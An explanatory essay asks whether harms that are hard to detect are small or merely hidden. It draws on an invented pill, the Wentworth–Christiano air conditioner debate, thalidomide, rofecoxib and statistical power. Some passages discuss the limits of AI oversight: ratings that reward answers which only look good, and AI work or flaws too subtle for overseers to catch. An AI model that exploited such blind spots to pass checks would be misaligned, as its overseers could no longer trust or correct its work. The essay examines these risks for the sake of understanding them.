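# Does Difficulty of Evaluation Imply Low Harm, or Does It Conceal Harm?

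## What makes an outcome hard to evaluate?

Evaluating an outcome means finding out whether something, such as a drug or a law, has left people better or worse off, and by how much. This is easy for some outcomes, such as a bridge collapse, where everyone knows where and when people died and engineers can examine the wreckage. Other outcomes stay in dispute for decades, and people draw opposite conclusions from the dispute. Some argue that an effect so hard to find must be close to harmless, because a serious harm would show. Others answer that a harm can be very large in total and still be hard to find if it is spread thinly over many people, arrives late or leaves no trace of its cause. The disagreement comes up in medicine, social policy, radiation rules and now the testing of AI systems.

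### An invented pill

Suppose that 10 million people take a new pill, and that it raises each one's risk of dying within a year from 1.00% to 1.05%. The pill causes 5,000 extra deaths that year, 105,000 instead of 100,000, but a doctor with 1,000 of these patients would expect 10.5 deaths instead of 10. Chance typically moves that doctor's count by about three in either direction, so a year with 8 or 13 deaths would be unremarkable with or without the pill. Ten years of careful records would hardly help, because the doctor would expect 105 deaths instead of 100, and chance typically moves the ten-year total by about ten.

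In this report, *harm* means being worse off than one would have been without the thing in question. Judging harm therefore requires comparing a person's actual life with one that nobody observes. A patient who died on the pill might have died anyway, and a patient who feels better on it might have felt better still without it. *Total harm* is the average harm per person multiplied by the number of people exposed, here 0.0005 deaths per person times 10 million people. Harm is *diffuse* when it falls on many people, each of whom loses little or runs a small extra risk, as in this example. It is *delayed* when it appears long after the exposure that caused it, as it would if the deaths came twenty years after the pill.

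The 1.00% is the *background rate*, which is how often the bad outcome happens without the suspected cause. To learn it, researchers need a *comparison group* of similar people who do not take the pill. The most reliable way to get one is a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who receives the pill and who receives a dummy. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a text for American judges, explain that random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differ in other ways that matter. But researchers may not knowingly give people something they suspect is toxic. For most suspected poisons, they have to compare people who happened to be exposed with people who were not, and those groups may also differ in diet, work or wealth. Medicines with a plausible benefit are the exception, according to the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference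 Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025). So the invented pill is one of the easier cases in this respect.

If a very large trial found the extra deaths, that would be *detection*, which means establishing that a harm is occurring somewhere in a population. The trial would not provide *attribution*, which means establishing that a particular case of harm had a particular cause. Of the 105,000 people who die, 5,000 die because of the pill, or about one in 21. If their deaths look like all the others, an autopsy can't identify them. Lawyers call this the distinction between general and specific causation, and Green and colleagues are firm that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, can establish only general causation.

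Air pollution in Britain shows that a harm can be estimated across a population years before it is identified as a cause of any one person's death. *A breath of fresh air*, by the Royal College of Physicians, estimates that air pollution caused between 29,000 and 43,000 deaths in the United Kingdom in 2019, and the college had already published a figure of 40,000 a year in 2016. Yet no one in the country had air pollution listed as a cause of death until December 2020, when an inquest concluded that it had contributed to the death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old who had died after an asthma attack in 2013, according to the college's *Communicating the adverse effects of air pollution on health progress report*.

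### Five sources of difficulty

The pill is hard to evaluate mainly because people die of so many other things. It multiplies the death rate by only 1.05. By comparison, in the 1950s the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. These multiples depend on the background death rate as much as on the harm. If the pill killed the same 5,000 people through a rare disease that otherwise killed 50 of its users a year, doctors would see a hundredfold rise and would probably suspect the pill within months.

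Delay also makes an outcome hard to evaluate. If the pill causes a cancer that takes twenty years to appear, a two-year trial will miss it, even with all 10 million users enrolled. By the time it appears, patients will have changed doctors, moved house and taken other drugs, which makes the cause hard to trace. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing advanced AI, makes the same point about chatbots. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, or the loss of a skill handed over to it, builds up over months of use, so a test that scores the chatbot's answers before release cannot detect it. This is a good reason to keep monitoring after release, but it is not yet evidence that such harms are common.

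Sometimes an outcome is hard to evaluate because no comparison group is left. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) pointed out that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a cause of disease, the usual studies will miss the cause and find only what makes some people more susceptible than others. If every adult in a country smoked twenty cigarettes a day, he argued, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Rose also gave a real but less certain example. Within Scotland, there was no visible relation between soft drinking water and deaths from heart disease, because all of the water was soft. A relation appeared only when researchers included the rest of the United Kingdom, where the water varies more. A technology that nearly everyone adopts within a few years creates the same problem.

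People can also disagree about what to measure even when they have plenty of data. One example is a 2022 argument among AI safety researchers about portable air conditioners. John Wentworth (2022), in *Preregistration*, described a popular type with a single hose. It cools the air in front of it but also blows indoor air out of the window, so warm outdoor air leaks into the house. Wentworth thought this was a major defect that buyers do not notice. Paul Christiano estimated the loss of efficiency at about 25 to 30%, and cited the official American efficiency rating and a reviewer's test. Wentworth then found that the reviewer had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine, and that 80% of the weight in the rating went to conditions in which the outdoor air was just 3°F (1.6°C) warmer than the indoor air, when the leak hardly matters. One commenter added that the verdict also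 depends on how much the owner cares about the other rooms in the house.

Much the same complaint applies to tests of AI systems. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, found that most of them examine one component, usually the model or its outputs, far from where people experience harm. For example, a system can treat people unfairly even if its training data passed a fairness test.

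Finally, whoever stands to lose from a bad result may help produce the evidence. In the air conditioner case, Wentworth quoted comments from the government's rule-making process which suggested that manufacturers doubted whether single-hose machines could stay on the market if the rating fully counted the leaking air. Such a company can influence the result without falsifying anything, by arguing for mild test conditions or, with a pill, by running a small, short trial. *The Watchtower Imperative* raises the same worry about AI developers, who have commercial reasons to release the products whose safety they judge, and concludes that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". That conclusion is too strong, because a developer also loses money and reputation if a dangerous product gets out, and an incentive to overlook problems does not prove that anyone overlooked them.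 Still, the incentive is a reason for outsiders to give less weight to a developer's report that it found no problem.

### "No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm"

Any of the five difficulties can lead to the conclusion that "there is no evidence that it does harm." In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned that readers routinely take this to mean there is evidence that it does no harm. Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. They found no statistically significant difference, which by convention means that if the treatments were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one they saw would occur by chance more than 5% of the time. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their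 results were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

According to Altman and Bland, this trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference the researchers were looking for was real. Two identical treatments would also produce a significant result about 5% of the time. Doctors could therefore learn almost nothing from the trial's non-significant result, which was about equally likely whether or not that difference existed.

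Weak studies miss benefits as well as harms. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks had reached statistical significance, but researchers who combined the trials found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Meanwhile, doctors had gone years without appreciating the treatment's value. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for health officials, similarly warns that an inconclusive study of a public programme does not show that the programme had "no effect".

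Altman and Bland thought the mistake most worrying in public health, where people were then citing an absence of evidence on subjects such as pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy ("mad cow disease") from cows. They advised asking first whether anyone had collected data at all and, if so, looking for an estimate of the size of the effect, with its margin of uncertainty. They also held that the case for a proper study grows with the seriousness of the suspected effect and the number of people exposed, which is close to saying that it grows with the possible total harm.

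Studies can provide evidence of no harm, but only of no harm above a given size. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Other methods can support the claim that an effect is too small to matter. In an equivalence test, researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether their data rule out effects that large. If they do, this supports the claim that any harm is below that limit. Whether the limit is low enough depends on how many people are exposed. An extra risk of 0.05% a year would pass as negligible in many trials, and this is exactly the risk that the invented pill adds.

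### Two answers

A *language model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. An *AI evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, which developers usually run before release. Developers commonly *train models on human ratings*. People score a model's answers, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, including answers that only look good to the raters. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

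Wentworth cared about air conditioners because the case bears on whether the world's major problems usually get noticed and fixed. People who think they do can treat difficulty of evaluation as evidence of low harm. Serious harms have victims, and victims complain, sue and change their habits. Each competent search that finds nothing also makes a large effect less likely, so whatever remains in dispute after many searches is probably small. Smoking, for example, had an enormous effect, and researchers who looked for it found it. On this view the pill example proves little, because its inventor stipulated the 5,000 deaths, and anyone can make up an undetectable harm for any product, even a harmless one. Christiano's side in the air conditioner debate similarly concluded that experiments and users' reports deserve more trust than clever arguments from simple models, which are poor guides to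 how things work in practice.

The opposing answer is that people notice harms that are concentrated, quick and easy to trace, largely regardless of the total harm. Buyers of an air conditioner feel its cold air but do not think to blame it for the warm air that comes in elsewhere, so they give it five stars. A search that finds no harm is evidence of low harm only if it could have found harm, and many searches could not. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay on AI oversight, applies this answer to future systems. As long as people can read and judge a record of what a model did, mistakes come to light and developers can correct them. With a system more intelligent than its overseers, the problems may be "too subtle for you to catch". The essay's author did not think that the models of the time had reached that point.

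Wentworth conceded that the air conditioner example cannot settle this. He picked it because it suited him, so being right about it would be weak evidence for his general view, while being wrong would count substantially against it. The answer still has practical consequences. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth considered a law that would make AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause. He expected such a law to help a great deal if people generally notice problems, because companies would fix faults before release. If people don't generally notice them, he expected it mostly to produce systems whose faults are too subtle for anyone to sue over.

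## Would a serious harm not become obvious sooner or later?

Some people argue that unnoticed harms must be small because someone would notice a serious one and warn others, even without a study. If a kettle gives its owner an electric shock, for example, the owner returns it and posts a one-star review, other buyers read the review, and the shop stops selling the kettle before any regulator investigates. Most owners can miss the fault as long as one of them, or a journalist, an insurer or a rival manufacturer, finds it and tells the rest.

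Rivals matter most here, because they profit from finding faults. It also helps that a fault can be easy to confirm even when it is hard to find. In a 2022 exchange with John Wentworth, Paul Christiano argued that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but that once somebody points one out, other people can usually check that it exists. A harm therefore stays hidden only as long as everyone with a reason to look for it misses it, and a larger harm gives more people a reason to look.

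Even Wentworth accepts a version of this for ordinary industries. The post that started the air conditioner debate was Wentworth's *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds...* (2022), where "takeoff speed" means how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He wrote that most industries have major problems that nobody fixes, but that these "can only be so bad", because real disasters would be obvious. (He expects far more capable AI systems to remove that limit.)

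However, the argument limits the harm per person much more tightly than the total harm. If people would notice any loss above a certain size, the total unnoticed harm is at most that size multiplied by the number of people exposed. Doctors could not notice the invented pill's extra risk, which would cause one death every two years among 1,000 users but causes 5,000 deaths a year among 10 million. So the argument is strong for products with few users but weak for anything that nearly everybody uses.

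### When experience teaches

The kettle is an easy case for four reasons. The shock was a large harm to one person, it came at once, kettles rarely shock people, and the victim knew the cause and could return the kettle. If the kettle gave its owner a mild headache once a month, the owner would probably blame bad sleep. If it caused an illness ten years later, the owner would have thrown it away by then.

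The last condition, that the victims can name the cause and do something about it, fails more often than one might expect. Wentworth's post gives two examples. Donors do not see what a charity achieves, so they keep giving to charities with mediocre results. Managers choose software for their companies, and in his experience in that industry they choose what looks good to managers, such as a handsome dashboard, while other employees have to use the rest of the program. In both cases somebody may know that the charity or software is bad, but that person does not decide whether to pay for it.

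Psychologists have studied the closely related question of when professionals learn from experience and when they only become more confident. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is predictable enough to offer valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

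Their example of success is nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers who asked them about particular cases found a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. This supports the argument from obviousness, since the nurses had noticed something that formal research had missed. But infants with an infection look different, and the nurses soon learned from a blood test whether they were right.

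Kahneman himself is the example of failure. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and he named this the "illusion of validity".

A doctor who prescribes the invented pill is in much the same position, except that nobody sends the statistics. Each patient who does well seems to add a little evidence that the pill is safe. Kahneman and Klein were writing about professional judgement, not about whether whole populations notice harms, but users also need usable cues and quick feedback. A million satisfied users, though excellent evidence that a painkiller works within the hour, are very weak evidence about how it affects the risk of dying twenty years later.

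### The single-hose air conditioner

Wentworth meant his air conditioner as an example of a product whose flaw stays hidden from its owner even after a summer of use. The model he found had an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5. Only four of its 104 reviews gave one star, and he saw none that mentioned hot air coming into the house. One person in the discussion had bought a similar machine after reading many reviews, none of which mentioned the problem, and was disappointed that the cool air never got beyond one room. The buyer worked out why only much later, while idly thinking about the machine. So this owner did notice that something was wrong, but for a long time could not have explained it in a review.

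Wentworth concluded that waiting does not solve such problems, because people who have not noticed a flaw will not start to notice it just because a few years pass. He thought regulation does not solve them either, because the regulator then has to notice the flaw. He was answering the common view that if AI systems improve gradually, people will see what goes wrong and fix it, as they do in other industries.

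In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Christiano replied that the flaw was smaller than it sounded. The air that leaves through the hose is much hotter than the air outdoors, so it carries out more heat than the replacement air brings in. If the same amount of air enters as leaves, then

share of cooling lost = (outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) ÷ (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature).

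Christiano guessed that the exhaust was about 130°F (54°C). With 90°F outdoors and 80°F indoors, the machine would lose 10/50, or 20%, of its cooling. He estimated the loss in practice at 25 to 30%.

Christiano also separated the loss from buyers' misjudgment of it, which he thought was much smaller. Buyers judge a machine mainly by how cool the room gets. If most of the warm air enters around that room's window, as the US Department of Energy assumed, buyers feel the leak as weaker cooling, even if they don't know the cause, and their ratings reflect it. They also care less about the other rooms. He guessed that buyers overestimate the machine's value by about 10% on average, and by about 30% in the extreme case of someone who cares about every room equally.

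Specialists had known about the flaw for years. Electricity companies had pressed the department to count the leaking air in its efficiency rating, and manufacturers had resisted. The result was a lenient rating that many buyers never saw.

### Wentworth's test

Wentworth owned a single-hose machine and decided to test it. In *Preregistration*, he published his prediction and his method in advance, a practice that stops researchers from choosing whichever measure turns out to suit them. He would attach a second hose made of cardboard boxes, run the machine both ways on a hot day, and compare how much cooler the room was than the air outdoors. He was about 90% confident that this difference would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his best guess was that it would double. Christiano expected it to be 33 to 43% larger. (A machine that loses 25% of its cooling delivers 75%, and 1 divided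 by 0.75 is 1.33.)

In June 2022 Wentworth reported the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. The outdoor temperature was 85 to 88°F (29 to 31°C) for most of the testing. The table shows how many degrees cooler the room was than the outdoor air.

| Fan | One hose | Two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Machine off | 13.1°F | 13.1°F | none |

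Both men were wrong, Wentworth by more. But the last row shows that the measure had failed. After the machine had been off for about an hour, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outdoors, perhaps because it was next to cooler rooms or because it warmed up slowly. Most of the difference Wentworth measured therefore had nothing to do with the machine. If a second hose had doubled the machine's own effect from 5 to 10 degrees, the measured difference would have risen only 28%, from about 18 to about 23 degrees. A high background rate hides the invented pill's deaths in the same way.

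Wentworth then compared the indoor temperatures with those from the run in which the machine was off. On the high fan setting, the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and by 5.1°F with two, almost exactly the doubling he had expected. Christiano's formula gave a similar result once Wentworth put in the measured temperatures. The exhaust was only 98 to 100°F with one hose, far below the guess of 130°F, and the formula now implied that two hoses would do 75 to 180% better.

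Wentworth told readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because he had not preregistered it. It may overstate the second hose's benefit, because he did the run with the machine off in the evening, when the outdoor temperature had dropped to 82°F. Had it still been 85 or 86°F, the room would probably have been warmer in that run, which would have raised both cooling figures by the same amount and made the ratio between them smaller. Subtracting 13.1 from the other numbers in the table allows for the weather. The machine's effect is then 5.6°F and 9.1°F on the high setting, an increase of about 60%, and 7.5°F and 9.6°F on the low setting, an increase of about 30%. This may overcorrect, since the room temperature seems to have only partly followed the outdoor temperature. The same afternoon's data therefore support anything from a 30% improvement to a doubling, depending on choices that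 Wentworth made, or could have made, after seeing them.

Christiano later summarised the argument in a comment under the first post. The best estimate on paper was now a 40% loss when cooling from 85 to 70°F. He had doubled his original figure to account for the cooler exhaust, halved it because the lower air pressure indoors also reduces how much air would have leaked out anyway, and multiplied it by 1.5 to allow for humidity. A 40% loss means that two hoses would deliver about 67% more cooling. He described the loss in the experiment as "too hard to measure" and saw no plausible way to get a corrected figure from the results.

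This mostly supports Wentworth's view of the flaw itself. A second hose costs about $20, on a machine that costs $300 to $500, and he thought it would be a doubtful purchase only if the improvement were well below 30%. Christiano's revised estimate of the improvement is far above that.

Wentworth's argument that buyers were making a mistake was weaker. Critics of the test results pointed out that shops also sold two-hose machines, so people who wanted one could buy one. They also said a second hose might require a bigger box, more expensive shipping and a different design. Wentworth answered that a company could ship the hose separately. One critic added that even with one hose the machine had cooled the room to about 66°F, which is colder than most people want. But the room was at about 69°F that evening with the machine off, which weakens the point. Another commenter said that in the Netherlands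 people need an air conditioner only a few days a year, so its efficiency hardly matters.

The length of the argument is evidence that a product can remain hard to evaluate after millions of hours of use. Two capable people had a formula, a government rating, a professional review and a room full of thermometers, and they still could not measure the efficiency of a household appliance to within a factor of two. But they disagreed only about how well the machine cools a room. Neither thought it was useless or dangerous, and if it had been, reviewers would probably have said so.

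### Is checking easy, or only easier than making?

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth generalised the example. He wrote that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find that it made his life worse in ways he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. He thought Christiano disagreed because Christiano believed that checking a solution is generally easy. He also thought this explained much of their disagreement about AI. Christiano expects people to hand much of the work of alignment to AI systems, while Wentworth expects that people who do this would often accept bad work without realising it.

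His best example, from the comments, is the neck pain he developed many times over the years while sitting at a desk. The screen was at an awkward angle and he had adjusted to it without thinking. The pain came only later, so it took some effort to work out the cause. The harm was not obvious even though it appeared within hours and the buyer was also the victim.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that he and Christiano held that checking is easier than making, while Wentworth had argued against a different claim, that checking is easy. Shah did not much care whether his refrigerator or keyboard had unnoticed flaws, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. He added that, for him and Christiano, the air conditioner had very little bearing on alignment.

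The claim Shah defended is plausible for many tasks. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a smartphone, which is much easier to choose than to build. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that a sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, and that anyone can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, though it takes a team of engineers years to write. There are exceptions, such as cryptography, which Leike mentions. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to recover them.

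The argument that serious harms become obvious assumes that ordinary people notice them while using a product, without looking for them. This requires checking for harm to be easy, not just easier than making the product. A person who could never build a phone can tell within a day whether she likes it, but not what ten years of looking at it will do to her eyes. She may never be able to tell that.

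Shah's reply explains why unnoticed flaws in household goods often matter little. A refrigerator with hidden flaws still leaves its owner better off than having no refrigerator. Most of Wentworth's examples are therefore missed improvements rather than harms, including the air conditioner, which cooled the room with one hose or two. A drug that raises the death rate is different, and we can learn little about it from the fact that people live happily with mediocre keyboards.

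Wentworth also offered little evidence that most goods are bad in ways people miss. One commenter said that when he learned more about popular products, he mostly found merits he had not known about. He added that anyone could find ways to improve any product given enough time, so the claim means little without a stated time limit. Wentworth agreed that the claim was testable but said that testing it would take deep research into many different things.

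In their 2022 exchange, Christiano asked for an example of software with a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth answered that he would not expect to notice such examples even if they were common, so failing to see any was at most very weak evidence that they are rare. The reasoning is sound, but it helps neither side. If people cannot see hidden flaws, then Wentworth has not seen them either, and his estimate of how common they are comes mostly from what he already believed. To settle the matter, someone would have to choose products without knowing how they would turn out, study all of them thoroughly, and count the flaws that users had missed.

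For AI, Wentworth relies on a narrower claim. He thinks people cannot safely leave the work of alignment to an AI system if their survival depends on it having even one property that nobody can check. This would be true even if most flaws were easy to see. Shah takes the same kind of failure seriously but considers it more manageable. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, he compared using AI for alignment research to hiring people, including people more competent than oneself. One risk he listed was a recruit who seems to do good work "only because you are bad at evaluating it". He thought the risks were more severe with AI, but that managers should still try to reduce them, as they do when they hire. The comparison is reasonable as long as managers eventually find out which employees were bad, but with some kinds of work they never do.

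### Correcting errors as they add up

Even if people miss individual mistakes, one can hope that they will correct the general pattern in time. This hope is most reasonable in what Christiano calls a *low-stakes* situation, where no small number of an AI system's decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, and that period is long enough for people to collect new data and retrain the system many times. This is probably true of a system that recommends films, but not of one that could seize control of a power grid in an afternoon.

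Christiano also gave a mathematical version. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T. Suppose ρ is $1 and k is 100. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is $100,000 after a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision, and $1 million after 100 million decisions, or one cent per decision. The system keeps making mistakes whenever conditions change, but retraining corrects them, and the average loss shrinks towards zero.

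Christiano assumed that no single decision could be disastrous to divide the alignment problem in two. Under that assumption, most of what remains is finding a good objective, meaning a way of scoring the system's decisions that rewards the right ones. He did not expect the assumption to hold in practice, according to a summary of his proposal that he accepted as accurate.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the losses that enter into the score. Christiano's argument first assumes that people can calculate the true value of every decision. He then acknowledges that they cannot, partly because it may take years to learn which decision was best. Suppose that each answer from an AI system wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, worth one cent, and that human raters score it as highly as a shorter answer. Retraining will never correct this, because the ratings don't mark it as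 an error, so the loss grows in proportion to T rather than to its square root. After 10 billion answers, the limit in the formula is $10 million, but the wasted time has cost $100 million.

The air conditioner was low-stakes in this sense. No single sale mattered much, and the manufacturer could have used its steady supply of ratings to improve the next model, but the ratings averaged 4.7 stars, which gave it little reason to.

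For this reason, trial and error can be extremely useful and still fall short. Shah has pointed out that it is consistent to believe that learning from experience is "incredibly valuable" for alignment and that people will not, by default, get enough of it or learn well enough from it. Christiano himself thought that a low-stakes situation could still be unsafe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change would have to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people could not understand what the AI systems were doing, he wrote, such a world could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces".

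## How large a harm can a careful study miss?

Researchers can find harms that no user or doctor would notice, because they can compare far more people than anyone meets in daily life. There is still a limit to how small a harm they can find, and they can calculate it before they start. The invented pill, which raises the yearly risk of death from 1.00% to 1.05%, does a harm so small that it would be hard to detect.

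### A trial large enough for the pill

Suppose researchers give the pill to n people and a dummy to n others, and compare the death rates after a year. Even if the pill did nothing, the two rates would differ a little by chance. The typical size of the chance variation in this difference is the *standard error*:

standard error = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

Here p₁ is the death rate without the pill (0.0100) and p₂ is the rate with it (0.0105). A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

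*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A common target is 80%. To reach it, the real difference must be 2.80 standard errors. It takes 1.96 to get to the threshold, and another 0.84 so that bad luck pulls the result back below the threshold only 20% of the time. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 637,000.

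The trial therefore needs about 637,000 people in each group, or 1.27 million in total. About 6,370 people on the dummy and 6,690 on the pill would die. A slightly longer formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, gives practically the same number. Larger differences are much easier to find. In an example from *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, surgeons need only 433 patients per group to tell a 5% rate of repeat operations from a 10% rate.

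With 10,000 people in each group, the pill trial would have about a 6% chance of a significant result, barely more than if the pill were harmless. About one in six of those significant results would wrongly suggest that the pill saves lives.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* also notes. Poor data can therefore greatly increase the size of the study needed. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain that random errors in recording who took a drug or who fell ill usually make a harm look smaller than it is. They add that such errors are more likely in studies of safety than of benefit, because researchers often define the harms less precisely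 at the start. If half the people in the pill group didn't take their pills, the average extra risk would fall to 0.025 percentage points, and the trial would need about 2.5 million people per group.

### Rare outcomes and common ones

The number also depends on the background rate. In every row of this table, the pill kills 5,000 of its 10 million users a year.

| Death rate without the pill | Death rate with the pill | People needed per group |
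|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | 0.0505% | 16,000 |
| 1% | 1.05% | 637,000 |
| 10% | 10.05% | 5.7 million |

The trial in the last row would need more people than the pill has users. In the first row, where the pill kills through a rare disease, doctors might not need a trial.

Thalidomide was close to the first row. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sleeping pill at the end of 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. If a woman took it while the embryo's arms and legs were forming, her baby could be born with hands attached directly to the shoulders. This condition, phocomelia, had been rare until then, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, an article about an American doctor who investigated the disaster. According to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*, routine tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic, so discovering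 the harm depended on doctors noticing the affected babies.

People noticed quickly that something was wrong but took longer to find the cause. They suspected heredity, pollution and nuclear tests before Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked the birth defects to thalidomide in late 1961. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* reports that some 10,000 affected children had been born by the time the drug had left the market in Germany and several other countries. Even a conspicuous harm with almost no background rate went unexplained for about four years. Without the limb defects, finding the cause might have taken much longer. Thalidomide also damaged hearts, kidneys and ears, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* points out that some of the damage also occurs in other conditions.

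Rofecoxib was an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, and it raised their risk of heart attacks, which are already common among older people. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) notes that drug regulators relied mainly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and that such systems are poor at detecting common events.

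Trials revealed the harm instead, though Merck had started them for other reasons. In VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, 18 of about 4,000 patients on rofecoxib had non-fatal heart attacks, compared with 4 of about 4,000 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart, and VIGOR had no placebo group to test that explanation. In APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the colon, 19 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had non-fatal heart attacks, compared with 6 of 1,299 on placebo, according to the counts in *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*. Merck then withdrew the drug, almost four years after the VIGOR results came out.

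David Graham, a drug safety researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had meanwhile studied the records of a Californian health system. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham and colleagues, 2005) compared patients on rofecoxib with patients on a rival drug, celecoxib. The odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were 3.6 times as high on rofecoxib at high doses, and 1.47 times as high at standard doses, which most patients took. The 95% confidence interval for standard doses, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.99 to 2.17, so a reader who looked only for statistical significance would have concluded there was no evidence of harm at those doses.

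*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, given to the US Senate, estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Graham thought that 30 to 40% of the victims had probably died, and he compared the total with the 5,000 to 10,000 children harmed by thalidomide. He got his range by applying the risks in Merck's two trials to all American users. An earlier report on his own study had put the number at nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative. The true toll is therefore uncertain by a factor of about five, and a heart attack at 70 is not the same loss as being born without arms. But by any of these estimates, rofecoxib's harm, which doctors could not see, had far more victims than the visible harm of thalidomide.

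Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a much larger figure, a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. This is 80 million users multiplied by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. It is probably too high, because patients in the trial were followed for about two and a half years on average, while many users took rofecoxib only when in pain.

Rofecoxib's harm was large enough for statistics to detect. If a drug doubles a yearly heart attack risk from 1% to 2%, a one-year trial with about 2,300 people per group has an 80% chance of finding it. Researchers could also have used medical records. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to compare each patient's use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. They found a significant association using only the first two years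 of data. This may overstate how quickly the method would have found the harm at the time, as they already knew which drug and which illnesses to look at. They also acknowledge that rising sales inflate this method's result, since more people take the drug in later months whether or not it harms them. A more conventional comparison between patients needed three years of data, which would still have been well before the drug was withdrawn.

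### Small effects on many people

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose showed that people at low risk can account for much of the total harm. In the figures he used, the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome was 0.7 per 1,000 for women under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for women aged 40 to 44. But women under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had about half of the babies with Down's syndrome, while women of 40 or over had 13% of them.

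From cases like this, Rose derived the *prevention paradox*: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it. A harm can likewise be large for a population but small for each person. Rose's example was clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug. In a large trial by the World Health Organization, it seemed to kill more people than it saved, though its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Among 10 million people, that would be 10,000 deaths a year, twice as many as the invented pill causes. Rose warned that risks this small can determine whether mass prevention does good or harm, yet be hard or impossible to detect. He therefore wanted adequate evidence of safety from anyone promoting a new drug or vaccine for everyone, but was willing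 to presume that removing an unnatural exposure, such as smoke, is safe.

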